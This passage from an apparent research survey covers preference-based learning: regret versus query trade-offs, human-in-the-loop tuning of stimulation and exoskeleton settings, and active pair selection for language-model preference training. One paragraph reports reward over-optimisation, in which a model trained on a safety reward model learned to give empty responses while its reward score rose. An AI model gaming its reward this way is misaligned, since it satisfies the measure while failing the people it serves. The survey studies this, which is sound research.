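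The study used 414 comparisons. Each trial lasted about five minutes, during which the patient tried to stand with one pattern while two trainers protected and assisted them. Clinicians judged which pattern worked better. If every comparison needed one new trial, the trials alone took about 35 hours. For one patient, the program's final list included all the patterns physicians had picked by hand, plus at least one good pattern they had missed. Sui and colleagues could not measure regret, because nobody knows which pattern is best.

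The patients also practised standing throughout the study, so it cannot separate the benefit of better stimulation patterns from that of training. This problem is common in the field. The review *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* reports that most of the evidence comes from uncontrolled case reports and small series that combined stimulation with intensive rehabilitation.

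Other trials take even longer. *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes the ESTAND study, in which people with spinal cord injuries used one setting for a whole day at home and compared it with the previous day's. Participants received 15 settings at each of eight clinic visits in this phase, so the full programme would take 120 days and produce at most 119 answers. The researchers used machine learning to map each person's preferences from these answers. Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*, argue that such personal tuning is necessary because injuries and symptoms vary so much.

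Some delays come from the body. In Parkinson's disease, the effect of deep brain stimulation on tremor appears within a couple of minutes, but its effect on walking takes an hour to settle, according to *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*. Measuring the walking takes another two minutes, so only seven settings fit in an eight-hour day. The paper suggests using patients' preferences in future, because these can reflect side effects that are hard to measure.

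The theory also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same, which is less likely to hold in a long study. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* warns that patients' conditions and needs change over time. In a study that tests one setting a day, an answer from the first week may no longer hold in the fourth month. A program that has almost stopped testing alternatives could then keep using a setting that is no longer the best.

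### Limits that regret does not set

Regret is a sum of losses, so enough later trials can justify any finite harm. In the two-controller example, the exaggerated question makes up for its extra loss within about 260 rounds for the plans considered there. A patient who compares one pair of settings a day would reach that point in under nine months. Few doctors would deliberately cause severe discomfort to gain 0.2 points a day, so in practice hard limits determine which trials are allowed.

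Every study described above had such limits or some other protection. Tucker and colleagues chose from gaits that engineers had computed in advance to keep the wearer stable. In the larger study, people also controlled when each walk started and stopped. Liu and colleagues restricted all settings to a safe region fixed beforehand. In ESTAND, participants set the stimulation strength themselves, according to comfort. Ramella and colleagues kept the peak push between 5 and 8 newton-metres, although the motors can produce 32.

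Safety limits make answers less informative, because the most informative comparisons are often between extreme settings. Suppose a limit in the two-controller example rules out the versions worth −8 and −12 but allows milder ones worth 0 and −1. The person would then pick the better one 73% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence would take 11 answers instead of one.

Limiting the range of settings can also exclude the best one. All eight people in the study by Ramella and colleagues ended up with hip extension assistance that peaked close to the earliest time allowed. This may partly reflect the model, because the researchers assumed a linear reward, which keeps rising to the edge of the range. But if people do prefer an even earlier push, no number of comparisons within the permitted range can find the best time.

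## Can a learner have both few queries and low regret?

A learner usually cannot have both few queries and low regret. The comparisons that identify the best behaviour soonest often involve behaviour that performs badly. A learner can ask fewer questions by skipping the less informative ones, but then it keeps making small mistakes that the answers would have corrected. The main exception is a task where one option is clearly better than all the others in every situation.

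### Finding a good option or using it

The conflict exists even in bandits, where the learner sees a numerical reward after every trial. Bubeck and colleagues were motivated by programs that play Go, which simulate many continuations before each move. Simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, and only the move the program finally plays matters, so they judged the learner by its simple regret. They proved that a strong guarantee on cumulative regret limits how small the simple regret can be.

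Suppose a learner's expected cumulative regret over $n$ trials grows no faster than $f(n)$ on every problem. Take any three or more options that succeed with different probabilities, none of them certain. For at least one way of ordering these options, the expected simple regret is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D f(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best options and $D$ is a constant. The ordering matters only because a learner might happen to favour the best option from the start. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a compact version, in which simple regret is at least $e^{-CR}$ for a cumulative regret of $R$ and some constant $C$.

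The reason is that a learner with low cumulative regret soon stops trying an option that looks bad, so a short unlucky run early on can make it reject the best one. An option that succeeds 60% of the time fails ten times in a row with probability about 0.0001, and a hundred times in a row with probability about $10^{-40}$.

For example, suppose the best of three options is 0.2 better than each of the others, and a learner tries all three equally often. After 300 trials, its simple regret is at most 0.007 and its cumulative regret is 40. After 3,000 trials, its simple regret is less than $10^{-17}$ and its cumulative regret is 400. The best possible cumulative regret grows as $\log n$, but a learner that achieves this can reduce its simple regret by at most some fixed factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

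This contrast matters mainly when trials are plentiful. Bubeck and colleagues found that for small or moderate $n$, learners designed for low cumulative regret can have lower simple regret than learners that test every option equally, because equal testing wastes trials on options that are already clearly bad. The exoskeleton studies allowed only 20 or 30 trials, sometimes with many more settings than trials, so minimising regret may also have been a good way to find the best setting.

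### When the informative actions are the bad ones

The conflict is sharper when some actions reveal which other action is best. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs such problems, including one whose actions form a binary tree. One leaf is worth 1 and the other leaves are worth 0. Except for the root, the actions on the path to the good leaf are also worth 0, and every other action is worth slightly less than 1. A learner can therefore find the good leaf by following the zeros down from the root.

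With 1,024 leaves, this takes ten queries, and in the worst case all ten give zero reward, for a regret of 10. If the root is worth 0.9, a learner that always chooses it has a regret of only 1 after ten rounds but never finds the good leaf. Searching leads to lower regret only if the task lasts more than about 100 rounds.

The second construction adds noise to the rewards. One ordinary action is worth 1 and the other ordinary actions are worth slightly less. A few additional actions are each worth slightly more or less than ½, and the pattern of high and low values encodes the best action's index in binary.

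Suppose there are eight ordinary actions, one worth 1 and seven worth 0.96, and three code actions worth 0.6 or 0.4. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. Trying each code action 180 times identifies the best action with 75% probability and adds about 270 points of regret. Picking an ordinary action at random and keeping it adds about 19 points over the same 540 rounds. Trying the code actions first leads to lower total regret only after about 10,600 rounds.

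Brukhim and colleagues prove a general version. If finding the best action takes on the order of $d$ queries, any learner that finds it with 75% probability within $T$ rounds has a regret of at least $d/128$ on some problem. Another algorithm has a regret of order $\sqrt T$ on the same problems, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, no learner can both find the best action this reliably and keep its regret near $\sqrt T$ when $T$ is well below $d^2$. In a longer task, the regret from reading the code is small compared with $\sqrt T$, so the conflict disappears.

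In these problems, every query is also a trial and returns a numerical reward, so the theorem doesn't cover preferences or learners that can act without asking. The two-controller example suggests that comparisons can create the same conflict, since the exaggerated controllers were both informative and harmful. But Brukhim and colleagues designed their problems to make the conflict as clear as possible, so the theorem doesn't show how common it is.

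### Acting every round but asking only sometimes

Dueling Posterior Sampling requests a preference for every pair of trajectories it runs. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) introduces PR-LSVI, an algorithm that can skip queries. It assumes that the rewards and the dynamics are both linear in $d$ known features. Each round has five steps.

1. Fit the reward weights to the answers so far.
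2. Add random noise to these weights and to the estimates of long-term value, with more noise where there is less data.
3. Compute the policy that looks best under the noisy estimates.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each.
5. Ask which trajectory was better, but only if the answer is uncertain enough.

Both policies count towards the regret, whether or not the program asks.

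For the last step, the program draws two sets of plausible reward weights, $w$ and $w'$, and checks how much they disagree about the two trajectories. If $x$ is the difference between the trajectories' features, the program asks when

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\left[\,\left|(w-w')^\top x\right|\,\right]>\varepsilon.$$

The weights follow a bell-shaped distribution that is widest in the directions the earlier questions covered least. The left side is then about $1.13\,\sigma\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}$, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. This is the coverage score from REGIME multiplied by a constant. If $\sigma=1$ in the earlier example with distance and energy, the pair that differs in distance scores 1.07 and the pair that differs in energy scores 2.26. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, the program asks only about the energy pair.

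The test measures uncertainty about the size of the reward difference, so it can trigger a question even when it is obvious which trajectory is better. Zhao and Jun criticised optimal design for the same weakness.

Skipping a question when the uncertainty is below $\varepsilon$ costs at most about $\varepsilon$ per round, or $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ rounds. Each question the program does ask reduces the uncertainty, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions are enough to bring it below $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Setting $\varepsilon=T^{-\beta}$ gives

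$$\text{regret}\approx T^{1-\beta},\qquad \text{questions}\approx T^{2\beta},\qquad 0\le\beta\le\tfrac12.$$

For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the trade-off looks like this.

| $\beta$ | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3/8 | 0.03 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many questions. At four seconds per answer, the questions in the second row take a person about seven minutes, and those in the last row take about 11 hours. The last row amounts to asking in every round. It corresponds to the setting of *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025), which proves regret of order $\sqrt T$ for a learner that always receives an answer.

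No algorithm can improve on these exponents in general. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023). Any learner that guarantees regret of order $T^{1-\beta}$ needs on the order of $T^{2\beta}$ answers on some problem.

The full regret bound includes a term of $d^{17/2}$, which is more than 100 billion with 20 features. The bound therefore exceeds the regret from the worst possible outcome in every round until the task has lasted tens of billions of rounds. The theorem shows how regret and the number of questions trade off as $T$ grows, but a designer could not use it to choose $\varepsilon$.

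### When one option is clearly best

The regret of 1,000 in the second row of the table comes from losing up to 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds. If every wrong choice loses at least 0.2, a learner that has estimated all the reward differences to within 0.1 always chooses correctly. It can then stop querying people without adding to its regret.

Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, AURORA, uses this idea in contextual dueling bandits, where the situation, such as the slope of the ground under an exoskeleton, changes from round to round. AURORA keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far and lists the actions that are best under at least one of them. If only one action is listed, it uses that action without asking. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare two actions from the list. At first it picks the two at random, but once the estimated regret passes a limit of order $\sqrt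 T$, it favours the actions that look better.

Let $\Delta$ now be the smallest advantage, across all situations, of the best action over the second best. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, AURORA's regret is at most of order $\dim/\Delta$ and its number of questions at most of order $\dim^2/\Delta^2$, where $\dim$ measures the complexity of the possible preference functions. Neither bound depends on $T$. AURORA does not need $\Delta$ as an input, and its regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$ even if $\Delta$ is tiny.

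The full bound on questions multiplies $\dim^2/\Delta^2$ by the cube of the number of actions, which is 1,000 for ten actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes this factor when rewards are linear in $d$ features. The regret is then of order $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of questions is of order $d^2/\Delta^2$. With five features and a gap of 0.2, these come to 125 for regret and 625 for questions, however many rounds the task lasts.

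However, their algorithm needs the size of the gap in advance, and its regret includes only one of the two actions. The other action is chosen at random in every round, even when there is no query. Ji and colleagues justify leaving it out by pointing out that someone who sees several responses from a language model can simply use the best one, but a patient has to experience both actions. If a random action is worth 0.5 less than the best on average, the uncounted losses come to 5,000 points over 10,000 rounds.

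### How realistic is a clear gap?

A clear gap is plausible when there are only a few distinct options, such as three controllers that work in different ways. It is unrealistic for a continuous setting such as step length, where the second-best value may differ from the best by a millimetre, making $\Delta$ almost zero. The lower bound from Sekhari and colleagues implies that, with two options and 10,000 rounds, a gap of about 0.014 is small enough that a learner with the best worst-case regret must ask in a constant fraction of the rounds.

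Tasks with many steps make the condition stricter. Sekhari and colleagues handle these tasks by running one copy of AURORA for each time step. The expert compares two actions by the outcome each would lead to if the expert took over afterwards, so the learner can end up better than the expert. The guarantee on the number of questions requires a clear best action in every state at every step. If a robot can easily recover from a poor action, that action does little harm and the gap is small. Recoverable mistakes therefore make it harder to know when to stop asking, although they made comparisons of single actions more informative in the theory of query complexity.

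Sekhari and colleagues also analyse tasks in which only some situations are close calls. If $T_\varepsilon$ rounds have a gap below $\varepsilon$, the regret bound gains a term proportional to $T_\varepsilon$, and the question bound gains one proportional to $T_\varepsilon^2$. If 1% of 10,000 rounds are close calls, then, ignoring other factors, the regret bound grows by a modest 100 or so, but the question bound grows by about $100^2=10{,}000$, which is no better than asking every round.

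This is only an upper bound, so the real number may be lower. But AURORA does handle near-ties poorly, because it asks whenever more than one action could be best, even if the choice barely matters. If two actions are equally good, it may never stop asking. PR-LSVI avoids this by accepting a loss of about $\varepsilon$ per round.

### Putting a price on each answer

To choose a row in the table, a designer needs to set a penalty for each answer in the same units as regret. Krueger and colleagues did this for looking at rewards in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, and tested several heuristics for deciding when to look.

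If each answer costs $c$, the total cost under the PR-LSVI trade-off is about

$$\varepsilon T+\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If each answer adds 1 point to the total and the task lasts 10,000 rounds, the total is lowest at a threshold of about 0.058. The learner then asks about 290 questions and has a regret of about 580. If each answer adds only 0.01 points, the best threshold is about 0.013, and the learner asks more than 6,000 questions. When the points per answer are fixed, the lowest total grows as $T^{2/3}$. According to Ji and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Tucker and colleagues (not the exoskeleton researchers) proves the same rate for bandits with costly reward observations.

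Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two options differ by 1 point, a person prefers the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. A query penalty of 1 therefore means that answering a query is as much of a burden as one round with an option that loses to the best one 73% of the time. The designer still has to decide whether that is right for a particular person.

If each query carries a penalty, the learner could ask only when the two best actions look close in value. This saves queries when the best action is already obvious. But close actions take the most answers to tell apart, and the learner gains the least from telling them apart.

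The two ordinary controllers in the earlier example differ by 0.2, and separating them took about 270 answers. Over the next 10,000 rounds, knowing which is better gains about 1,000 points compared with guessing, so the questions are worthwhile if each one deducts 1 point. If the options differ by 0.05, the learner needs about 4,300 answers to gain 250 points. At 1 point per question, it should ignore differences below about 0.13, so a rule that looks for close options also needs a minimum difference.

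### Asking often and learning little

A learner can also have both many queries and high regret. Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some learners can ask a question in every round while their regret grows in proportion to $T$ for a very long time.

The criticised methods use optimism, a standard principle in bandits, which means the learner assumes that an uncertain option is as good as the data allow and tries it. In an ordinary bandit, trying the option reveals its reward, so the uncertainty shrinks. A comparison reveals only how two options differ, so it helps only if the learner compares the right pair.

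Cen and colleagues proposed one of these methods, VPO, in 2025. It judges each option relative to a fixed baseline but draws both options for a comparison from its current policy. Li and Yan give an example with three options, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. A is the baseline. If the first comparison happens to be between B and C, the learner finds out nothing about how either compares with A, so it assumes both could be much better than A. It then keeps comparing B with C, and the answers never correct this assumption.

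Li and Yan prove that this happens with probability at least 16%. When it does, the learner falls short of the best policy by at least ½ in every round after the first, for up to about $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\lambda}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner considers possible and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If $r_{\max}$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

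Always comparing the new option with one from a fixed starting policy does not solve the problem. Suppose the starting policy nearly always picks an option worth 0, and the learner must choose between options worth 10 and 8. Both beat the starting option almost every time, so thousands of answers may not show which is better. A person asked to compare the two directly would pick the better one 88% of the time.

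Li and Yan's remedy is to compare an option from the current policy with one from the previous policy, then use the current policy as the baseline for the next update. As the policy improves, the learner compares good options with good options. Wu and Sun use the same pairing and note that drawing both trajectories from one policy, as Christiano and colleagues did, produces nearly identical pairs once the policy settles.

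With this change, regret grows as $T^{(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+2)}$, which is about $T^{0.52}$ when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The bound no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It applies to bandits with finitely many options, and the learner still asks a question in every round.

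## Is simulation still cheap for language models?

For a language model, a rollout is one generated response, and in a preference query, a person compares two responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Many methods also treat prompts as independent, which makes the task a contextual bandit. The learner then has no dynamics to learn, so the theoretical rollout bounds no longer include the part that came from exploring the environment.

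The assumption that simulation is cheap holds almost perfectly for single responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. They estimate that this took 600 GPU hours, or about 1.2 seconds on one graphics processor per response. A bad response does no harm if nobody acts on it, and no person has to be present while the model writes. The gap between simulation and reality also mostly disappears, because the generated text is exactly what a user would have received.

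### Ten times fewer labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind. Their baseline was offline RLHF, which collects every comparison on the initial model's responses, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy. Their algorithm matched offline RLHF with 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000.

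The algorithm handles 64 prompts at a time.

1. Generate. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. Choose. An ensemble of 100 small networks, which share one language model as their base, predicts which response would win. The program picks the pair with the highest ensemble disagreement.
3. Ask. The teacher compares the two responses.
4. Update the reward model and its ensemble.
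5. Update the policy, using these responses and 16 more for each of 64 new prompts, which the teacher never sees.

One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The rule gave its lowest score to the answer pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and its highest to "positive" and "Neutral."

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues changed the size of each policy update. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a response beats its rival, the update now pushes its probability up in proportion to

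$$p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Without $\varepsilon$, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages the better response more than it discourages the worse one.

The tenfold saving comes from both updating the model continuously and selecting informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues also ran the online algorithm with random pairs and report that each change brought a large gain. Selection alone therefore accounts for less than a factor of ten, but they give no separate figure for either change.

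The online algorithm needed fewer comparisons without more simulation. It generates 32 responses per comparison, or about 640,000 for 20,000 comparisons. The offline baseline generates two responses per comparison and two more each time it trains the policy on a prompt, or about 800,000 for 200,000 comparisons.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all of these questions in place of people. It had been trained on human feedback, which the count of 20,000 does not include. Its answers followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the learner also assumed, and the same reward model was then used to measure the final win rates. The experiment therefore shows that the policy learned to score well on this reward model from fewer answers. In Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments, the benefit of selecting questions disappeared when crowd workers replaced a simulated teacher of this kind.

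Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million comparisons doing the work of a billion. They fitted each algorithm's win rate after $n$ comparisons with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended it. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. Small errors in the fit matter a lot at that distance. If the offline exponent $b$ were 10% larger and the curve still passed through the same point at 200,000, the projected gain would be about 460 instead of 1,000.

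### A test against random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests selection against a stronger baseline, random pairs of responses from the current model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO treats

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as likely, its reward is 0.3. The loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, so learning to predict preferences changes the model's own responses directly.

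The selection rule first picks the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable. From those prompts, it then picks the pairs of responses with the largest difference in this implicit reward. The tests used several AI judges and four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. For the largest model, three versions of GPT-5 compared the responses during training and then judged the trained model against the starting one.

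| Judge | Win rate with random pairs | Win rate with selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Two of the three judges rated the model trained on selected pairs no better than the one it started from. Selecting pairs did not consistently improve results for the smaller models.

Selection sometimes made training more stable. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from harmlessness comparisons, random pairs lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. Selected pairs lowered it by less than half a point. But the result was reversed under one judge when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general instructions, losing 9 points with selected pairs and gaining 1 with random ones. Each average comes from only three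 runs, so a single collapse can determine which method looks better.

Selection also took much longer. One cycle of generating, choosing and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

### Two good responses make a poor lesson

Melikidze and colleagues tested the effect of choosing training data with a rule designed to minimise regret. Each prompt had responses from 30 models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. An ensemble reward model estimated the quality of each response, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge decided which was better. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the finished datasets.

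Double Thompson sampling (DTS) picks its two responses much as Dueling Posterior Sampling picks its two policies. MaxMinLCB, another regret-minimising rule, picks the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response it might do worst against. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that favor pairs of responses with large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the best response under one random draw of the rewards and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality.

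The table shows the gain over the initial model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO. The last column gives the gain on a separate benchmark for reward models trained on the same data.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 22.4 |
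| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 33.9 |

The regret-minimising rules chose good responses, as intended. On the judge's five-point scale, the preferred responses in DTS's pairs averaged 4.86, higher than with random choice. But the rejected responses averaged 4.58, so the model learned from comparisons between two good responses. With DRTS, the preferred responses averaged 4.75 and the rejected ones 1.97.

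With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. But the advantage depends heavily on the training method. With SimPO, DRTS beat random choice by only 1.5 points. The reward-model gains are also uncertain. Over five repeated runs, possibly with different settings, DRTS averaged 27.7 and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the single result for random choice.

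### Why the results disagree

The three studies differ in almost every part of the experiment.

| | Asghari and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pairs from the initial model | Random pairs from the current model | Random pairs from 30 models |
| Selection rule | Ensemble disagreement | Unpredictable prompts, then large reward gaps | Likely best against likely worst |
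| Training | Reward model and policy, updated together | Online DPO | DPO, IPO or SimPO on a finished dataset |
| Judge | Gemini-based reward model | Reward models and GPT-5 | 235-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Labels saved | About 90% | None consistently | At least 83% with DPO |

The baseline probably explains most of the difference between the first two. Random pairs from the current model already benefit from online updating, since they show the model's latest responses. Selection gained less over such pairs in the robot experiments too.

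A selection rule also needs varied responses to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues reran DRTS with smaller groups of models. The gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7 with only the 15 largest models, but was 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. One small model's responses to a prompt may be too similar for selection to matter much.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests only one rule for choosing pairs, and that rule's second step favours pairs for which the model already predicts a clear winner. A rule based on ensemble disagreement would skip many of those pairs. The training method may matter too, since Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results without a separate reward model.

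*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports better results using DPO with a different rule for choosing pairs. For each pair, the program calculates how the model's parameters would change to raise the reward of each response. It gives priority to pairs whose changes differ most from those of earlier pairs, using the same coverage score as REGIME. Longer responses produce smaller changes, so the program rescales all the changes to the same size to avoid favouring short responses. The paper reports that this method outperformed existing selection methods across several models and datasets.

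Studies also disagree about whether the two responses should be close in quality. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, divided a dataset into three parts, containing the prompts whose responses varied most in quality, those with uniformly good responses and those with uniformly poor ones. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with SimPO on the uniformly good third won 25% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, compared with 4% when trained on the most varied third and 18% when trained on everything.

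This seems to contradict the success of DRTS, but the benchmark and training method explain part of the conflict. With SimPO or IPO, DTS did at least as well as DRTS on AlpacaEval, even though its pairs were also uniformly good. With SimPO, however, DTS lowered scores on instruction-following and mathematics tests. Close pairs of good responses may therefore improve style but harm other abilities, depending on the training method.

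Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred response in every pair, so they favour asking about near-ties. They prove that this can save many answers. Suppose there are 20 unrelated pairs, 19 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. A rule that considers only uncertainty asks about every pair almost equally often and needs on the order of $20/0.1^2=2{,}000$ answers. Their rule stops asking about the 19 easy pairs early and needs on the order of $20+1/0.1^2=120$ answers.

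Zhao and Jun give a second algorithm, the first for this problem with a guarantee that the number of labels adapts to the difficulty of the dataset. The main term in that number is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, but the constant grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. These results are for a linear reward model on top of a fixed language model. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

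### What a label costs

The estimated cost of a human preference label has risen from less than a cent in the 2017 cost comparison to $0.67, a figure Lee and colleagues cite in the data-map paper. Reading two long responses takes more effort than watching two clips, and $0.67 would pay for more than five minutes of work at the wage used in 2017. At $0.67 each, the 180,000 comparisons that Asghari and colleagues saved would have cost $120,600.

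AI labels are far less expensive than human labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4o reference score costs about half a cent, 1/134 as much as a human label.

The figures from *ActiveUltraFeedback* show when selection is worth the extra computation. Random choice needs two responses per prompt, while selection needs all 30. The following comparison for DPO scales the published GPU hours and uses the upper end of the range for selected pairs.

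| | 60,000 random pairs | 10,000 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| GPU hours for generating | 40 | 100 |
| GPU hours for selecting | 0 | 5 |
| Human labels at $0.67 | $40,200 | $6,700 |
| AI labels at $0.005 | $300 | $50 |

Selection adds 65 GPU hours and uses 50,000 fewer labels. That many human labels would cost $33,500, so selection lowers the total cost unless a GPU hour costs more than about $515. The same number of AI labels would cost only $250, which lowers the break-even price to about $3.85 per GPU hour.

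If the AI judge runs on the same machines, the comparison doesn't depend on the price of a GPU hour. The judge took about as long to score a response as the models took to write one. Generating and labelling 60,000 random pairs would then take 80 GPU hours, and generating, selecting and labelling 10,000 pairs would take about 112. Selection would save computing only if about 7,100 selected pairs or fewer were enough. These figures leave out the final training, which takes less time with fewer pairs.

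The twentyfold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also seems less serious when people provide the labels. If each cycle covers 64 comparisons, the batch size in those experiments, the slowdown adds three minutes of computing to $43 of human work. The main problem is then that the selected pairs were no better than random ones.

### Cheap labels and trustworthy labels

An AI judge's preferences don't always match people's. Melikidze and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time on one benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. People also disagree with each other, so some of the disagreement isn't due to errors by the judge.

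The judge's mistakes matter mainly because many of them are systematic. The judge runs without randomness, so repeating a question produces the same answer. A preference for a certain style affects thousands of labels in the same direction, and more labels from the same judge make the model better at satisfying that preference. If the mistakes were random, more labels could make up for them. An answer that is right 62.7% of the time carries about 0.05 bits, so about 21 of them would carry as much information as one perfect answer and would cost 11 cents, still well below the price of a human label.

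*Random Is Hard to Beat* includes an extreme case of over-optimisation. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from a reward model designed to judge safety. At first, its responses averaged 206 characters. After 300 training steps, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and from step 500 onwards all were. Meanwhile, its win rate according to the reward model rose from 50% to over 70%, although a person would have noticed the problem after reading a few responses.

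A good benchmark score does not guarantee a good judge either. Melikidze and colleagues tried a reward model that scored 84% on a standard benchmark for judges, compared with 74% for the judge they chose. Using the reward model's scores as labels made the trained models significantly worse.

The cost of a trustworthy AI label therefore includes the human work of checking it. One compromise is to use AI scores to decide which pairs people see. At the prices Lee and colleagues give, scoring 1,000 examples and sending a third of them to people would cost about $226, compared with $670 for having people label them all. People would still decide the labels, but the AI scores would influence which kinds of response they compare. Lee and colleagues' experiments used existing labels, so they don't test how well this works when people answer new questions.

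### When a rollout takes hours

Simulation can take much more computing when the model acts as an agent that writes software or carries out research over many steps. A task that occupies one GPU for an hour uses about 3,000 times as much computing as an average response in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

Suppose each project takes one GPU hour to produce, at $4 an hour, and a specialist paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to compare two finished projects. Each answer then costs $50 in specialist time. With a random pair, producing the projects adds $8, for a total of $58 per answer. Producing 16 projects and choosing the most informative pair adds $64, for a total of $114, so selection has to cut the number of answers roughly in half to break even. A smaller set of candidates might be better, even if the questions were less informative.

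Stopping weak candidates early would reduce computation, but some mistakes appear only at the end. Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models should respond before generating anything, and Asghari and colleagues suggest selecting prompts as well as responses. Both ideas would be more valuable for agents, because avoiding a rollout saves much more computation.

Judging also becomes harder. Two programs may both pass their tests while one contains a flaw that appears months later, and a specialist might need longer to find the flaw than the agent took to write the program. Asghari and colleagues propose having an AI explain why one response is better and a person check the explanation. This could save time if checking is easier than judging from scratch, but a persuasive explanation could mislead the person.

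The other parts of the cheap-simulation assumption also hold less well. An agent that sends emails or changes a database needs a safe copy of those systems to practise on, and the copy may behave differently from the original. Even a long conversation needs a user who replies. A simulated user lets the model practise without a person, but the model may learn habits that work only on the simulated user.

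### Trials on live users

A company can also collect preferences by showing its users two responses and asking which they like better. It can then get answers without paying annotators, and the questions come from real use. But regret matters again, because each response is now part of the service and a bad one can waste a user's time or mislead them.

In the quality scores from Melikidze and colleagues, the best of the 30 responses to each prompt averaged 4.93 out of 5. The table shows how far below that average the two responses in a pair would fall, added together, if users had received the pairs each rule chose.

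| Selection rule | Average score of responses shown | Total shortfall per pair |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.77 | 0.30 |
| DTS | 4.72 | 0.41 |
| Random | 4.04 | 1.76 |
| DRTS | 3.36 | 3.13 |

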